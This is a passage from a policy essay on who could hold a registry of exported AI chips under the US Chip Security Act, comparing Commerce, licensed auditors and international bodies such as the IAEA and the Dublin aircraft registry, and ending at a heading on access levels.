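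On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the three bills to the final defence act. People familiar with the talks told the reporter Maggie Eastland that the bills had changed very little and that leaders might publish the package within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

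The negotiators had not published the final text when Eastland reported, so the exact wording of the record clause is still unknown. Eastland describes a duty to fit exported chips with "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". That is closer to the later House versions, which allow stock checks, than to Cotton's original, which required location verification. The power to keep a record is identical in Cotton's bill and the June amendment, so it has probably survived. It is harder to guess who would have to supply the data, since the two texts differ most on that point.

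If the act becomes law in mid-December 2026 with the June version's deadlines, Commerce must propose rules by about mid-September 2027 and finish them by mid-December. The neocloud in the Bangkok order sells its 125 servers in October, between those dates. Cotton's 180-day deadline would have fallen in June 2027, before the sale. Neither version sets a deadline for the record itself, so Commerce could start it early or never.

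### What Commerce could do with it

Commerce's main advantage over a chipmaker is that it can compel companies to supply data. Under the June amendment, a company that refused would be breaking the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind US export controls. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, while a criminal case needs the Justice Department to indict and extradite. A Thai reseller with no American assets may not fear a fine, but it would probably fear BIS refusing to license its next order.

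Commerce could keep one record for Nvidia, AMD and every other designer whose chips fall under US export rules, so customs officers would not have to ask each chipmaker. The record would omit Chinese accelerators outside US jurisdiction, but the export rules aren't meant to track those.

The record would be most useful when used with the licence files. Suppose that in January 2028 the neocloud applies for 4,000 more chips. An official could open the record, find 1,000 servers near Bangkok, pick 20 at random and ask an inspector to find them. If 125 of the 1,000 were missing, the chance that all 20 were still there would be about (7/8)²⁰, or 7%, so the inspector would have a 93% chance of finding at least one missing after checking 2% of the servers. This test requires a list of serial numbers, because otherwise the neocloud would choose which 20 machines to show. Avellar and Grunewald argue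 more generally that inspections can confirm the right chips are present only if inspectors know which chips those are. They also recommend checking that the machines run.

Honest buyers could gain too. Cotton's bill states that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and quicker shipments to more countries. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. The neocloud might then benefit from a clean record, which would give it a reason to keep its entries accurate.

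### Permission without a duty

The record clause uses only "may", so the Secretary could obey the law without keeping any records. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with current enforcement and, later, with checking compliance with an international AI treaty. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but reads the clause correctly.

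Other duties have softened as the bill has moved through Congress. The May 2025 version required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted. The committee text of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks, but under the June amendment the rule "may include" one. The March text also required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June amendment requires Commerce to go only as far as its own recommendations to Congress.

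Congress would also have trouble noticing if the record were empty. The June amendment requires reports to Congress on security mechanisms, updated annually for several years, and a yearly assessment of foreign competition. It does not require reports on how many chips the record contains or how old the entries are. An annual count of the entries, and of those an inspector had checked, would cost little and show whether Commerce was using the power.

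### A small agency with old computers

According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS was struggling to carry out its existing checks in July 2026, mostly because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not fully close the gap. C4ADS linked hardware purchases worth about ten times that amount to a single Nvidia customer, Megaspeed.

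A registry would add ongoing routine work for the Commerce Department. At the 0.45% annual failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a registry of one million chips would need about 4,500 corrections a year for faulty parts alone, or 18 every working day. Each correction would be small, but if clerks fell behind, inspectors would waste trips looking for chips that operators had sent back for repair.

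Software could do much of this. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online BIS platform where companies would upload export documents and language models would check them against each other. They also want private firms to carry out many of the checks, since on-site inspections cost too much to use routinely. Commerce could therefore hold the record without a huge staff if it bought a modern system and set up a scheme to accredit those firms. The Chip Security Act's record clause provides no money for either.

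### Information from the people it polices

A government record begins with what companies report. In December 2027 the neocloud that sold 1,000 chips without a licence can tell Commerce that it still has 8,000, just as it could tell Nvidia. But lying to Commerce is an offence, and Commerce can ask other people. The reseller can confirm how many servers it delivered in March, and the power company or the landlord might know that a row of racks has been switched off.

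The June amendment's options for proof reduce this dependence to different degrees. A location signal comes from the chip, so the operator has to tamper with something to fake it. An audit brings an outsider into the building. An attestation is only a signed promise that all the chips are accounted for. The amendment reserves attestation for American companies and their subsidiaries that can show they keep secure control of the hardware, and for others that the Secretary judges reliable. The Thai neocloud would need the Secretary's approval to use it, or would have to accept audits or location checks. These are probably the right companies to trust, but a dishonest employee of an American company with a data centre abroad faces the weakest check.

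Rehman points out that audits need only be "periodic", which allows inspectors to come on a schedule the operator knows. A smuggler could then borrow servers for the day. Commerce can avoid this by choosing random dates, which the requirement also allows.

### What the next administration might do

Commerce has repeatedly changed its policy on AI chips. In May 2025 it dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and models. In November 2026 it removed the programme that made foreign data centres count their chips twice a year. US law lets the department allow or block advanced chip exports without input from Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, which carries a Reuters explainer.

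Because the record is optional, a new Secretary could stop updating it without repealing anything. The June amendment also lets the Secretary waive the Act's requirements, but only after finding that the security mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that ordinary export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get the figures 30 days before a waiver.

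Commerce also has mixed motives, though weaker ones than Nvidia's. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. According to Eastland, the administration also backed an Nvidia-led lobbying campaign in 2025 to keep another chip bill out of the defence act. A department that has approved a sale has some reason not to look for evidence that the sale went wrong. However, Commerce earns nothing from the chips themselves, and Congress can summon the Secretary and ask to see the department's records.

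### One database to steal

A complete Commerce record would put in one place what a spy must now piece together from many companies' files, and would also cover the data centres of US allies.

The June amendment gives the record little specific protection. Its instruction that the Secretary "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" applies to the later, enhanced security mechanisms, and the separate paragraph on the record has no such instruction. Avellar and Grunewald also criticise the outdated technology of the agency that would store the data. If Congress wanted the record, the strongest case for more money would be for securing it.

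Commerce could reduce the damage from a leak by storing only the country for most chips and the exact building for high-risk ones. That record would be less useful to a spy, but also to an inspector, who would have to ask the neocloud for the address of any lower-risk chip.

### Objections to tracking and objections to a record

A distributor could compile a list of who bought which chips in a spreadsheet. The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the tracking requirements are untested and possibly infeasible doesn't apply to such a list, because it concerns technology for locating chips. A list would still impose compliance costs, and the wider data clause would extend them to resellers and data centres that have never dealt with BIS.

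The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, made a longer case against the 2025 version, mostly about what the bill might put inside the chip. Designers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a hacker who broke the location mechanism might find chips in American military or hospital systems. The Senate bill also required Commerce to study ways to change how smuggled chips work, which the Center saw as a step towards a kill switch that an attacker could trigger.

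The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while giving the government access to them. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The example is a good argument against building hidden access into hardware, but it has no bearing on the record clause, because a record of sales needs no such access.

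Two of the Center's points do apply to a registry. First, BIS might not be able to make sense of the data. A chip in a Singapore server could belong to the regional cloud of Google or Microsoft, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model, and its location would be the same in both cases. A record that also names the end-user would solve part of this problem, which is a reason to want a record as well as tracking. But the name alone would not reveal a shell company, so somebody would still have to check who owned it.

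The Center also worries that foreign buyers concerned about privacy and control over their data will turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. A Commerce list of their data centres could deter them even if the chips contained no tracking. The June amendment's yearly assessment of foreign chips and its waiver address this concern, but only after sales have begun to suffer.

Supporters have answered the technical objections mainly by changing the bill. The June amendment drops the study of ways to alter smuggled chips and does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes, or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a set area. An earlier substitute draft in the House Rules Committee's files allowed audits and company certifications in place of signals from the chip. Supporters can also point to Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with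 Nvidia, and to Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

Supporters also reply that the stakes justify the drawbacks. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, endorsed the bill as part of an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants any chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Her version would require recording only the destination country, which would be easier to defend to foreign customers than a list of buildings.

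### The nuclear materials database

The US government already runs a registry with compulsory reporting for another strategic good. The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) is its central account of plutonium, enriched uranium and some other nuclear materials. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, runs it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian users. A contractor does the daily work.

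Under this system, a licensed site that ships a gram or more of plutonium or uranium-235 must file a report by the end of the next working day. The receiving site must file its own report within ten days, so staff can match the two. Each site also counts its stock at set intervals and reports a balance, which is the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out or was lost.

Commerce could ask the Bangkok neocloud for the same calculation. By December 2027 the neocloud would have received 8,000 chips, returned perhaps 27 faulty ones, received 27 replacements and sold 1,000. It should have 7,000 left, and the smaller rental company should have reported receiving the 1,000 it bought. If the neocloud hid the sale, its books would show 8,000 chips but an honest count would find 7,000. It would have to falsify the count as well, which an inspector could catch. This method suits chips better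 than uranium because chips are counted in whole units, while small amounts of uranium can be lost in pipes.

NMMSS works because the people who report to it need a US licence to operate, and American inspectors can visit them. Its coverage abroad has been far worse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that the United States could not fully account for the nuclear material it had sent overseas, because its agreements with other countries did not require regular reports. In 1993, US agencies trying to trace American highly enriched uranium abroad could confirm the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, or about 7%.

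The Chip Security Act would start with that harder half of the problem, since it requires reports on chips sent abroad but not on those that stay in the US. Commerce's one quick way to enforce reporting would be to have BIS make a full set of reports a condition of the next licence, since the neocloud will want newer chips within a year or two. This would not work on a buyer who never plans to order from America again.

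## Could an independent or international body hold it?

People call three different arrangements "independent", and each leaves some outside party able to pressure the custodian. An independent custodian does seem to avoid the problems with Nvidia or Commerce holding the registry. Nvidia has a commercial reason not to examine its customers too closely, and Commerce has little leverage over a foreign buyer that no longer needs American chips.

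| | Contractor running a government's database | Private firm licensed by a government | Body created by treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The department, usually by tender | The firm applies and a regulator approves it | Member states, usually through a council |
| Who pays it | Taxpayers | The companies that have to use it | Member states, or users through fees |
| Who can overrule it | The department, on anything | The regulator, on the rules and on the firm's licence | The council |
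| Who can close it | The department, by ending the contract | The regulator, by withdrawing the licence | The members, by agreement or by leaving |

A government contractor running the registry would not be independent in practice. A contractor runs the US nuclear materials database day to day, but federal agencies decide what goes into it and who sees it. Hiring one for chips might get BIS better software, but a Thai neocloud that objected to a US government list would object just as much to a contractor-run one.

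A licensed private custodian is a more workable option. American banks already use a similar system for swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another. Since the 2008 financial crisis, US law has required them to report these deals to private firms called swap data repositories, which register with a federal regulator that can demand the data. For chips, the most developed proposal that relies on licensed firms would have them check the hardware but not keep the registry.

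### Auditors who work for the importer

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes a scheme, developed with Onni Aarne, that would require importers of some controlled goods to hire an audit firm accredited by BIS. The firm would write a plan for catching diversion, which BIS would have to approve. Its staff would then visit the data centre at random times, count the servers and inspect a few more closely. They would report any evidence of a violation to BIS, which could also penalise the firm if it neglected its plan. The big accountancy firms could apply for accreditation, as could inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas.

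Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the price of the chips, which implies a price of about $50,000 each. At the same rate, auditing the 8,000-chip order would cost $20,000 a year on a $400 million purchase, and inspectors would visit the hall near Bangkok about every eight weeks. If the visits came at random, the chance of none in the six months after the October sale would be about e^−3.4, or 3%.

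The budget is about $3,000 a visit, which looks tight for travelling to the site, counting 1,000 servers and opening a few of them. But even triple that cost would be trivial compared with the price of the chips.

BIS could not make these visits with its present staff. Grunewald reports that the agency has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that it does about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls. The proposed rate would require 840 visits a year for every million AI chips. Supervising the auditors would take far less work. Grunewald's very uncertain estimate is that three people could set up the scheme in two to five months and six to 14 could run it.

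The weak point is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. A firm that reports 125 missing servers in Bangkok will lose that client, and perhaps others who hear about it. The fear of losing its accreditation gives the firm a reason to report them anyway, but only if BIS is likely to discover an omission, so BIS would have to re-inspect some sites itself. BIS could also assign auditors at random and pay them from a common pool that importers fund, though that would give up some of the price competition Grunewald is counting on. Manufacturers could apply to be auditors too, and if Nvidia did, it would again be judging its own customers, as it did with Megaspeed.

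Accredited auditors would make a Commerce registry more reliable, but they wouldn't replace it either. The firm that audits the neocloud knows which chips should be in its data hall. The smaller rental company that buys 1,000 of the chips may hire a different firm, and neither firm would see the other's files. Someone has to combine the records, and in this scheme only BIS deals with both.

### Who runs the international registry?

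Researchers have proposed an international registry several times, mostly without specifying who would run it. Sastry and colleagues list one among their ideas for making AI development more visible and leave "policymakers" to set it up. They use that word for any authority that can change rules or behaviour, including standards bodies, coalitions of governments and decision-makers at AI companies, so a registry run by Nvidia would technically fit. This breadth is reasonable in a survey of options, but it means the paper does not support any particular custodian.

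Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a treaty. Chip owners would register their chips and locations with a "central regulator", which Scher and Thiergart do not identify. Who runs the regulator is crucial, because they assume that the cheats will be well-funded governments. Neither government would believe a regulator based in the other's country. Their more practical suggestion is for international inspectors to visit data centres, count the declared chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They think this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

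*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identity and log its transfers "from fabrication to data centre to destruction". If a chip went missing, the last holder on record would be responsible. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

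That would be easy to organise but would not help much with the 8,000-chip order. If the designer were Nvidia, the registry would show TSMC making the chips and Nvidia selling them to the server builder. None of the six is a server builder, distributor or reseller of the kind in the example, so the registry would trace the chips only about as far as Nvidia's own sales files do. Belfield's fuller version would add reports from sellers and resellers, but it does not settle whether one government would keep the list for the others or the allies would set up a joint office. Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards and monitor compliance, but the chip registry would come first and would not initially belong to it.

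*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two registries as parts of a "pause button" that could stop the training of dangerous AI systems. One would collect factories' production volumes and sales. The other, a central chain-of-custody database, would record each chip's serial number, owners, transfers and declared use. The paper would give this database to a new international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspector of nuclear sites, or on Intelsat.

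These models have little in common. The IAEA sends inspectors and can take a case to the UN Security Council. Intelsat began as a group of governments that jointly ran communications satellites and did not police anyone. For the production registry, Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states agree on lists of sensitive goods and each state enforces the lists itself. They accept that the new body might have no power over governments, in which case it would keep the data and issue warnings, and national regulators and suppliers would decide whether to cut off an offender. They say little about funding, beyond suggesting international help for countries that cannot afford inspections.

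The one detailed design for an international registry is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. Under the draft treaty, governments would file the registers, and companies would not deal with the international body directly. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would list every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025. The list would include locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days.

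The treaty's technical body would have to approve each transfer, with 14 days' notice. If Thailand were a member, the neocloud could not lawfully sell its 125 servers in October without approval. The neocloud also could not pass off the missing chips as broken, because the draft treats a broken chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction.

The body would be independent of Nvidia but not of the United States or China. Those two countries would initially be the only members of its executive council, which would appoint the director-general for a four-year term and could dismiss them. The council would also adopt the budget, and its members would pay for it. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Thailand would supply data but have no vote. Every member, including Thailand, would have to accept a ban on large AI training runs as well as the registry,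 even if it only wanted to stop smuggling.

### The aircraft registry in Dublin

States have already set up an international registry of claims on aircraft, run by a private operator. When an airline stops paying a loan secured on a plane, the plane may be in another country, where the courts may not recognise the lender's claim. The Cape Town Convention gives lenders a type of claim, the "international interest", that every member state has to recognise. States adopted the convention on 16 November 2001, and it entered into force on 1 April 2004 (University of Oslo, *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*, 2001). A separate protocol applies it to aircraft, and the registry opened when that protocol took effect in March 2006.

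Suppose a bank lends an airline the money for an engine. Under the aircraft protocol, their written contract has to identify the engine by manufacturer, model and serial number. The bank then registers its claim online. If the airline has pledged the same engine to someone else, the claim registered first generally wins, and an unregistered claim loses to a registered one. Nobody has to register, but information.aero's *International registry of mobile aircraft assets* calls registration "legally mandatory" in practice for anyone who wants priority. A press release on Zawya, *UAE latest country to sign Cape Town Convention*, put the number of manufacturers supplying serial numbers at 43, so the registry has a list of real machines to attach the claims to.

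The convention requires only the debtor to be in a member state, and the creditor can be anywhere, according to the text published by the Government of Manitoba, a Canadian province. The registry is in Dublin. Aviation Finance's *Irish-based International Registry of Mobile Assets contract renewed for five more years* describes its millionth registration, which concerned a Rolls-Royce engine that a Singaporean company was leasing to a Malaysian airline with finance from a German bank.

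Four groups share control of the registry. The member states wrote the treaty and can choose a new supervisor. The supervisor is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, acting through its council of states. Under the treaty, which acts.co.za's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment Act, 2007* (2007) reprints as South African law, the supervisor is responsible for setting up the registry and for appointing and dismissing the registrar, the organisation that runs it.

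ICAO takes advice from a commission of experts. ICAO's *Doc 9893* limits the commission to 15 members, who serve renewable three-year terms, and lets states nominate replacements for those who leave early. The arrangement seems to work smoothly. ICAO's *International interests in mobile equipment* records that in February 2016 the council approved changes to the registry's regulations that the experts had recommended two months earlier.

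The fourth group is the registrar, the company Aviareto. ICAO put the job out to public tender in January 2004, and Aviareto beat bidders from Canada, Singapore and Spain, according to FlightGlobal. SITA, an airline IT company, owned 80% of Aviareto at the launch and the Irish government 20%, FlightGlobal reported at the time. ICAO later renewed Aviareto's contract for another five years. By January 2019 users had registered assets worth more than half a trillion dollars, according to SITA's *Aviareto confirms Ireland at the center of global aviation* (2019).

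Airlines and banks pay for the registry through fees set by ICAO, which the aircraft protocol ties to the reasonable costs of running and supervising the system. These users can't get easier treatment by threatening to leave, because there is nowhere else to register. Grunewald's auditors would not have this protection.

The treaty also provides for replacing the registrar or the supervisor. ICAO has to make sure that a new registrar would get the rights it needed to keep the registry running, so the registrar, Aviareto, could not withhold the database in a contract dispute. If ICAO became unable or unwilling to supervise, the states would have to hold a conference and designate another body, according to the protocol article reprinted on acts.co.za. The registrar is also liable for some of its own errors. The Data Center Validated End-User programme had none of these protections, and BIS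 ended it with one rule.

States make the registry binding by joining the treaty and writing it into their own law, as Manitoba and South Africa did. A court in a member state must then respect a registration made in Dublin. ICAO doesn't need police or inspectors, because national courts handle enforcement when a lender asks.

The aircraft registry is a good template for running a chip registry, but it gives smugglers no reason to use one. A bank registers its claim on an aircraft because it could otherwise lose its money. A neocloud that sells 125 servers without a licence gains nothing from an accurate entry. The aircraft registry also records claims, not locations, so an engine could end up in a country under sanctions and its entry would still be correct.

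Setting up an international registry also takes time, even when no state stands to lose a strategic advantage. The states behind the convention adopted a protocol for mining, farming and construction equipment in 2019, and it needs its own registry. UNIDROIT's *Appointment of a Supervisory Authority for the MAC Protocol registry* (2022) shows that the registry still had no supervisor two and a half years later. UNIDROIT, the intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts such treaties, was considering whether to take on the role itself or create a separate body.

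### States that report on themselves

The IAEA, the model that AI researchers mention most often, relies on governments for its records, though researchers sometimes imply otherwise. It does not collect records directly from most of the companies that hold uranium. Under the standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, the government sets up a national accounting system, sends the agency an opening inventory, reports changes each month, and files a balance after each physical count. Inspectors then check the accounts against the material. The American database described earlier supplies the US reports to the agency.

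A chip version would add an international registry to the national ones. In the Bangkok example, the Thai government would collect figures from the neocloud and send them to the custodian, which would compare them with the American record of exports to Thailand. This is a strong check on shipments that cross a border, because two governments report each one. It would not check the October sale, because both companies are in Thailand and only the Thai government would report it. If the neocloud gave the Thai government false figures, the government would unknowingly pass them on.

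The International Atomic Energy Agency has also struggled to detect what states do not declare. Iraq submitted accounts for its declared nuclear material in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors understood the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement, which states can choose to sign, that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. Undeclared chips would be harder to find, because a server room needs fewer unusual materials than an enrichment plant. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with the power of 1,000, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100.

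The nuclear inspection system also took a long time to build. States founded the IAEA in 1957, and Belfield notes that they settled the model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. AI chips made at the start of such a delay would be scrap by the end.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to put all their material under inspection, and they choose which civilian sites to offer. A chip treaty that treated the leading AI powers the same way would leave out most of the chips, because, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, the majority are in American data centres. Yet the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to apply its rules to chips inside the United States. Congress has been cautious about requiring reports even to the US government, so it seems unlikely to vote for reporting to an international body.

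### What independence would buy

The best argument for an international custodian is that foreign governments and companies might trust it with data they would keep from the Commerce Department. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law worried that American tracking would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and a custodian outside the US government could reduce that risk. Unlike a chipmaker, it would also have no chips to sell. The aircraft registry is some evidence that such trust is possible, since airlines and lenders from countries with poor relations use the same database. But they also get cheaper finance from it. When FlightGlobal covered the contract award, SITA claimed the registry could cut leasing rates by up to 30%.

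Governments would have to make registration worthwhile for chip owners. They could require a clean registry entry before granting the next export licence, as Commerce could with its own record. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest going further and cutting unregistered owners off from firmware updates. Lenders could also encourage registration, since they already accept accelerators as security for loans to neoclouds. The Cape Town Convention lets states add protocols for other kinds of valuable, individually identifiable equipment, and a protocol for accelerators would make lenders want every chip registered. Such a protocol would probably bring in the large, indebted operators but miss a shell company that paid cash.

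With either kind of custodian, national governments would keep the power to compel reports. An international custodian could ask the Thai government for the neocloud's records, but only a Thai official could fine the neocloud for refusing. If a government is slow or corrupt, or wants the chips to pass through, the custodian could only complain to its members, who might not act.

Funding is the easier problem. If Grunewald's figures are about right, inspecting a million chips costs $2.50 per chip each year. A $20 levy when a chip leaves the factory would cover eight years of inspections and add 0.04% to a $50,000 price. Chipmakers would pay the levy but could not choose the custodian or negotiate the rate, so the custodian would depend on them less than an auditor depends on the company that hires it. Annual contributions from governments are riskier, because a government that disliked a finding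 could pay late. In the design by Scher and colleagues, the two countries that the body most needs to watch would provide its whole regular budget.

Withdrawal is harder to guard against. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, obstructed inspectors who had found gaps in its plutonium accounts, left in 2003, and now has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join to get chips or chip factories and then leave with them, so they would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. The custodian would still have the old entries, so everyone would know how many chips the country had taken with it and where they were last recorded. Exporters could then refuse further sales. But an old list of chips goes out of date faster than an old list of uranium, because a country can move its servers in a weekend and buy replacements from another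 supplier.

An international body would still be subject to politics, but it might make political interference easier to see. Commerce could quietly stop updating its record, whereas the other members would see a government block the body's budget or expel its inspectors. The body could also split the data cryptographically so that no government could read or alter it alone.

### Would China join?

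China has joined international registries when it had something to gain. According to UNIDROIT, it sat on the drafting and final clauses committees at the 2001 conference that adopted the Cape Town Convention, which provides for an international registry of financial interests in aircraft. China ratified the treaty in 2009, when its airlines were buying many planes. It also lets the IAEA inspect some civilian nuclear sites.

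A chip registry offers China much less. Its most immediate purpose would be to stop chips reaching China, and joining would mean declaring any smuggled chips already there. Belfield expects an international AI agency to leave China out because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at the export controls, and Western fear of espionage. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a list of where everyone's computing power is. Taiwan would also be a difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to it joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a workable precedent, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

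The United States could attract members by offering them chips. Scher and colleagues would do this by presuming approval for sales between members and denial for sales to anyone else. Offering chips this way would reverse the main purpose of US chip policy since 2022, which Congress is about to tighten. More plausibly, both governments could become frightened enough of advanced AI to want limits on it, and accept a registry so that they can check each other. Barnett cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But both sides wanted to limit the missiles those inspectors counted, whereas neither government now wants to limit its own chips.

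Without China, the registry could still detect diversion, which is what most of its supporters in Washington care about, because diversion begins in countries that would be members. If the thousand chips from Bangkok vanish from Thailand's account and don't appear in any other member's, the custodian knows that they have left the system, even if it can't see inside China. Belfield argues that such a club needs only the states that make the chips and their essential inputs, which are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those states are enough to control supply, but to follow the chips afterwards, the club would also need Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and the other places they pass through, and it would have to keep adding members as smugglers changed their routes.

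A registry without China would be of little use for an agreement to limit AI development. It would omit Chinese-made accelerators and any chips smuggled into the country before it began. Barnett warns that enough untracked hardware in states that refuse to cooperate could make tracking infeasible. Even if China joined, both it and the United States may keep large numbers of chips in military data centres closed to inspectors. Satellite images, power supplies and purchase records could give a rough idea of what is inside, but they would not reveal the chips' serial numbers.

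## Who should be allowed to look up an entry?

The Chip Security Act's record clause does not specify who may consult the record. Elsewhere, the June text from the House Rules Committee directs Commerce to ask the public how "entities" should share information securely, but does not specify how they should. The custodian would therefore have to write most of the access rules, starting with how much information one query can return.

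### One chip, one company or the whole record

In a status check, a user looks up one serial number. For example, a customs officer can type in a server's number and learn whether anyone has reported the server stolen or missing. The answer can be a single word, so one check does almost no harm.

A company search returns every entry under one name. For the neocloud near Bangkok, it would list 8,000 chips with their arrival dates, supplier and address. A competitor could use that to estimate how much the neocloud had spent and how much computing power it had to rent out, and a thief would learn where the chips are kept.

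Analysis of the whole record looks for patterns across companies. Avellar and Grunewald want a central registry partly because it could reveal inconsistencies between reports. If only the buyer reported the October sale, software could catch it this way even if nobody suspected either company. But this kind of query can also do the most harm, because it requires access to the whole record, which a spy could copy.

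A user who runs enough status checks can learn what a company search would show, and searches on a few hundred companies would reproduce most of the record. Access rules therefore have to limit the number of queries each user sends as well as the type.

### How FinCEN lets people in

The closest American precedent is a database of who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, required about 32.5 million companies to name their beneficial owners, the people who control a company or own at least a quarter of it. Congress wanted investigators to be able to identify the people behind shell companies, which chip smugglers also use. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, keeps the names in a non-public database.

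The access rule, eCFR's *Availability of beneficial ownership information reported under this part*, makes every report confidential, with exceptions. Federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement need no court order, but a senior official must certify in writing why the information is relevant. State and local police need court authorisation. Foreign investigators must go through a US agency.

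A bank needs a company's consent to look up its entry, unlike the police, who would warn a suspect by asking. The bank must keep proof of that consent for five years. It may use the information only for customer checks that the law requires, and may not store it in China or Russia. If a foreign government demands the information, the bank must tell FinCEN within three business days. Requiring consent is workable for banks because a company that wants an account has a reason to give it.

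Agencies must also train their staff, audit themselves every year and keep a permanent log of who asked, when and why. When FinCEN proposed these conditions, 42 attorneys general objected that they would impede state and local investigations, according to NAAG's *Coalition of Attorneys General Urge Federal Treasury Bureau*.

The Government Accountability Office's *Illicit Finance* (2026) describes monthly reviews in which FinCEN staff sample the log and look for weak reasons, searches that don't fit the stated reason, and unusually heavy use. By March 2026 they had found nothing wrong. This is only mild evidence that the safeguards work, because so few people were searching. According to the first report in the series, also titled *Illicit Finance*, four agencies with 100 approved staff had run nearly 1,700 searches by late October 2024.

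FinCEN has done worse with a separate database of reports from banks. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that about 14,000 outside users searched it through FinCEN's website, while 11 agencies received complete copies and gave about 35,000 people access to them. FinCEN had not documented why it began giving out copies, and it never rechecked whether those agencies still needed them. It now plans to reassess each agency every five years. The custodian of a chip registry should therefore have analysts search the data on its own system and give out no copies.

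### What is left of the database

In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all US companies and US persons from reporting, which removed about 99% of the companies the law had covered. On 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US persons had already filed, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. The database held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, of which only about 15,000 came from foreign companies, so the deletion would leave roughly one report in a thousand.

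FinCEN plans to delete the records in a single sweep, expected by February 2027 (National Law Review, *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to stop it, but it is unclear whether the deletion has already begun (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). Two local prosecutors have filed a separate suit, arguing that investigators cannot know in advance which companies will matter, so the names are useful only if the government collects them beforehand (CBS News, *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*). The same is true of chips, since nobody inspecting the Bangkok order in March 2027 would know that 125 servers would leave in October.

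The database also has fewer users now. Of the six federal agencies FinCEN first admitted, three have left, including the FBI. When GAO reported in June 2026, FinCEN had not admitted any banks or local police and had no firm date for doing so. FinCEN blames the fall in searches on lawsuits and its own rule changes. But searches dropped in October 2024, two months before the first court ruling it cites, so the agencies may also have found the data less useful than they expected.

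The careful access rule did not protect the data collection itself. Congress had ordered FinCEN to collect the names, but the Treasury still exempted almost everyone from reporting. The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to keep its record but not require it to, so a later Secretary could end it even more easily.

### A level for each user

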